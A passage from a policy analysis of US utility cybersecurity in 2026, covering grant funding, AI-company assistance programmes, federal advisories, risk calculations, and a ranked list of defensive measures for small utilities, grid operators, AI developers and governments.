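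Similarly, in September Congress extended a law that helps companies and the government share information about attacks, but only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

People arguing over grants have mostly cited AI as a reason to spend more on ordinary security. StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reports that officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee told Congress that federal money helps smaller governments withstand faster, AI-powered attacks. These officials clearly think that fear of AI helps their case, though it may not persuade Congress.

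Even a full renewal would provide little money for each water system. If states passed on exactly 80 percent of $300 million and local governments spent all of it on water, each of the country's 152,000 public water systems would get about $1,600 a year. In practice, schools, police departments and hospitals need the money too.

### New help in autumn 2026

Worry about AI has also brought utilities help they probably would not have had otherwise. An executive order of 2 June directed federal agencies to help local utilities and other essential services get AI-based security tools. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that officials had contacted the electricity industry earlier in the year because AI companies seemed about to release models that could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

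| Programme | Announced | Size | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Watershed 250 (White House and Texas) | 31 August | Six-month trial, budget not stated | Free assessments, tools and help with repairs for Texas water utilities |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (OpenAI) | 3 September | $1 billion, worldwide | Subsidised AI models, training and technical support for essential services |
| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program (Anthropic) | 8 October | Budget not stated | AI models, on-site engineers and threat research for companies that protect infrastructure |
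| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation (Accenture, Dragos and SANS) | 20 October | About $10 million, up to 500 utilities | Free software, hardware, installation and training for US utilities with under $100 million in yearly revenue |

AI was only one reason for these programmes. The White House had been preparing the Texas trial for months before the July attacks, according to *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026). The trial offers AI tools among other services from 13 companies. But Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026) emphasises attacks on internet-facing controllers, and promises ordinary assessments and hands-on repairs. The foundation linked its launch to attacks on more than 100 water systems. The foundation's offer is evidence that real attacks prompt help, but only weak evidence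 that fear of AI does.

The two AI companies' programmes are much more clearly connected to AI. OpenAI's is the largest by far, but its $1 billion consists of access and services. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) points out that many operators also need more workers who understand physical systems. Anthropic had already offered state and local governments $15 million in credits for its models, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government. That would cover 150 smaller governments at the maximum amount.

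Anthropic's October programme reaches utilities only indirectly. It provides models and engineers to 11 founding partners, including Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Rockwell Automation, which then look for weaknesses in their customers' systems. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, found that the company didn't specify who would pay for the computing, or how partners would test and install fixes without interrupting a utility's service.

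Anthropic acknowledges that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (quoted in Johnson's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026)). Its earlier project, Glasswing, gave selected organisations its strongest models to search for software flaws. The organisations found many, but Anthropic (2026) concedes that this has not yet reduced the risk enough, because flaws are harder to verify and repair than to find. Glasswing also began with large technology and finance companies, and OT suppliers complained about being left out (Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026)).

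All this help covers a small part of the need. Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute (2026) estimate that more than 50,000 utilities fall below their revenue limit, so 500 places would serve fewer than 1 in 100. Texas alone has more than 7,400 public water systems. Each place is worth about $20,000 on average, which could make a difference to a small town. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that another new service, the Water Watch Center, heard from over 100 systems between its launch in August and late November. That is a good start, but it is fewer than 1 system in 1,000.

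The donors also have something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI provide their own models, and the foundation provides Dragos' monitoring software, which a utility may later have to pay for. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) reports that the software shows operators which devices are on their network. This would help a utility that has lost track of its equipment, whatever Dragos' motives.

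Free tools could still displace repairs by using up staff time. Anthropic says one state's security team used its products to find more than 40 weaknesses in a matter of hours. If a small utility got a list like that and needed three hours to check each item, the work would take one employee three weeks. In a department of two people, that could easily delay the removal of an exposed modem. No published case shows this happening, but AI could more plausibly displace repairs this way than through public opinion.

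### Ordinary repairs against AI-written attacks

In August 2026 five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers. At the top of their advisory, they tell operators to list all their controllers, install critical patches, keep controllers off the internet, strengthen passwords and other access controls, watch for unauthorised activity, switch off or secure unneeded functions, and look for signs of an earlier break-in. None of these seven measures concerns AI. The agencies also ask utilities to pass the advice on to contractors, who may have left equipment exposed without the owner's knowledge.

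The FBI and EPA had given much the same advice after the July water attacks, though nobody has shown that AI played a part in them. The overlap makes sense because disconnecting a controller from the internet or requiring a strong password blocks a script whether AI or a person wrote it.

Each repair reduces one or more factors in the risk formula:

| Repair | What it reduces |
|---|---|
| Listing all devices | Nothing directly, but the other repairs depend on it |
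| Disconnecting devices from the internet | The number of attempts that reach a controller |
| Passwords and patches | The chance that an attempt succeeds |
| Monitoring | The chance of success, and the damage if staff respond in time |
| Backups and manual operation | The damage from a successful attack |

Repairs that work equally well against all attackers reduce the baseline risk and the marginal risk by the same proportion, as in the earlier example of taking exposed water controllers offline. Some repairs may work less well against attackers with AI, but these can still be worthwhile. Suppose attacks on a group of plants would cost $10 million a year without AI and $30 million with it. A repair then stops 80 percent of the harm from attackers without AI, but only 60 percent of the harm from those who have it:

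| | Without AI | With AI | Marginal risk | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million | 3 |
| After the repair | $2 million | $12 million | $10 million | 6 |

The risk AI adds has halved and the total harm has fallen by $18 million, even though the uplift has doubled. A utility should therefore judge repairs by the harm that remains, not by the uplift.

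Another reason to favor ordinary repairs is that the evidence on AI is so uncertain. If AI turns out to add very little to the risk, the repairs will still have protected the town's water from existing attackers, but money spent only on countering AI will have been wasted.

### What ordinary repairs leave open

AI may make repairs less effective when they depend on defenders acting quickly. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association told S&P Global that some models enable attacks in days or weeks instead of months or years, so the industry has to produce and install fixes just as fast. That is difficult for plants that can install patches only during a planned shutdown. If a plant patches a flaw six months after it is announced and attackers need three months to exploit it, the plant is vulnerable for three months. If AI cuts the attackers' time to a few days, the plant is vulnerable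 for nearly six months.

Human monitoring has the same problem. Suppose staff check their screens every 12 hours and would recognise any intrusion still in progress. They would catch about half of the attackers who need six hours. In Booz Allen's laboratory test, AI models once needed about 16 minutes. Staff would catch only about 2 percent of intruders that fast (16 minutes out of 720). A large company can use software that automatically isolates suspicious connections, but it has to make sure that a false alarm won't interrupt the process.

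Disconnecting a controller protects it no matter how fast the attacker is. But large operators can't disconnect everything, because they need to coordinate many sites. Some attackers will also get in through suppliers. Measures aimed at AI itself could help reduce the remaining risk.

AI developers can train their models to refuse harmful requests and use filters to detect misuse and block accounts. These measures make attacks harder and sometimes expose the attacker, but they are far from complete. The person who broke into the Monterrey water utility's office network used two commercial models to do it. Stricter filters would also obstruct defenders, because a plant engineer testing a controller may ask the same questions as an attacker.

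Developers can also delay or restrict a release. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This keeps any new abilities in those models away from most attackers for a while, but it doesn't affect models that are already public, and rivals still offer models of similar ability. One company's pause therefore probably removes only a small part of the risk that AI adds, and a pause by all the leading developers would remove more.

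Open-weight models limit what these measures can achieve, because developers can't enforce safeguards on downloaded copies. If the best open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, restricting a closed model delays wide access to its abilities by about half a year. That may be enough time for a power company to install a patch during a planned shutdown, or for a town to find its modems, but the delay won't prevent harm unless utilities act during it.

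The last chance to limit misuse of an open-weight model is before its release. A developer can test whether the model helps people attack industrial equipment and, if it does, withhold the weights or train a version without the dangerous abilities. But one government can't stop developers in other countries from releasing similar models, so utilities still have to prepare for attackers who have them.

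### Ranking the measures

The best order depends on who is deciding, because different organisations are responsible for measures such as changing a town's passwords and filtering an AI model. The ranking below favours measures that work with or without AI, take effect soon and don't require skills that the organisation lacks. It is a judgement, since nobody has measured how much harm each one prevents.

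| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small utility | Find and disconnect exposed devices | Replace missing and default passwords | Keep backups and practise manual operation | Install patches and get outside monitoring |
| Grid operator | Restrict remote and supplier access | Practise restoring many sites by hand | Isolate intruders automatically | Use AI to find and fix flaws |
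| AI developer | Test for industrial misuse before release | Filter requests and investigate misuse | Pay for repairs as well as scans | Offer free scans |
| Government | Get exposed devices offline | Fund assessments and grants reliably | Test powerful open-weight models before release | Require secure settings on new equipment |

**A small utility** should start with its internet connections, because attackers used these in July and closing them needs no knowledge of AI. To find them, it will probably have to ask its contractor and phone company what they installed. If staff need remote access, a secure gateway can replace the direct connection. Passwords come next because they cost almost nothing and protect devices the search missed.

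Backups rank above patches because they work after any kind of attack. In Braham, Minnesota, the crew isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). Nobody lost water, because the tower usually holds enough for two days. Patches are still worth installing, but many old controllers no longer get them. A utility this small should accept free AI tools only if the offer includes someone to do the repairs.

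**A grid operator** has more staff than a small utility and has usually dealt with the simplest weaknesses already. Its worst risk is an attack on many sites at once, so it should look first at the connections that reach many sites, such as shared control centres and suppliers' remote access. Practice in restoring power by hand comes second because it limits the damage even if every digital defence fails, and it also helps after storms and physical sabotage. Automatic isolation ranks higher than it does for a small utility because a grid operator faces more capable attackers and has people who can manage the false alarms. AI could be particularly useful for examining rare equipment that no security company studies, but the operator must be able to fix the weaknesses it finds.

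**An AI developer** should test its model before release, the only stage at which it can still prevent every kind of misuse. The tests should compare how people of different skill levels perform on industrial equipment with and without the model. For a company that releases open weights, this testing matters more than everything else in its row. A company with a closed model can correct some mistakes later through filters and account bans, and should tell utilities and the authorities what it learns from those measures. Helping to repair flaws ranks above scanning for more because, according to Anthropic, finding them is no longer the hard part. Working with manufacturers may be especially worthwhile, since one better default setting can protect thousands of plants.

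**A government** can do the most about exposed devices, and the cost may be low. If securing a site cost $5,000 (an invented figure), securing all of the roughly 1,900 exposed Rockwell sites in the United States would cost $9.5 million, slightly less than the new foundation's budget. Finding the owners is harder than paying for the work. Most of the exposed addresses are on mobile networks, so mobile operators could probably identify and warn many of the owners.

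A legal requirement would help with owners who ignore the warning. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, wants a federal directive requiring basic controls. But CISA's binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies, so they don't cover a town's waterworks. A new law would avoid the procedural objection that helped defeat the EPA's memorandum in 2023, but it would still face the objection about cost unless it came with funding.

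Steady funding ranks second because exposed devices will reappear as contractors install new equipment. Former CISA director Jen Easterly has called for at least $3 billion over several years, partly to replace old controls and strengthen manual operation. She has also called for the government to rebuild the agency's staff. The amount is open to debate, but a smaller sum that arrives every year may do more good than a large one that stops, because a town can't hire a technician with a grant that might lapse.

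Tests of open-weight models come third, ahead of rules for new equipment, because nobody can reverse a harmful release. The tests would do little to protect a town whose pump has no password, but they could do a lot to reduce the small chance of a regional blackout. Rules requiring secure settings on new equipment would eventually protect almost every plant. But controllers stay in service for 10 to 15 years, so utilities replace only about 7 to 10 percent each year, and most of today's equipment would still be running five years after the rules took effect.
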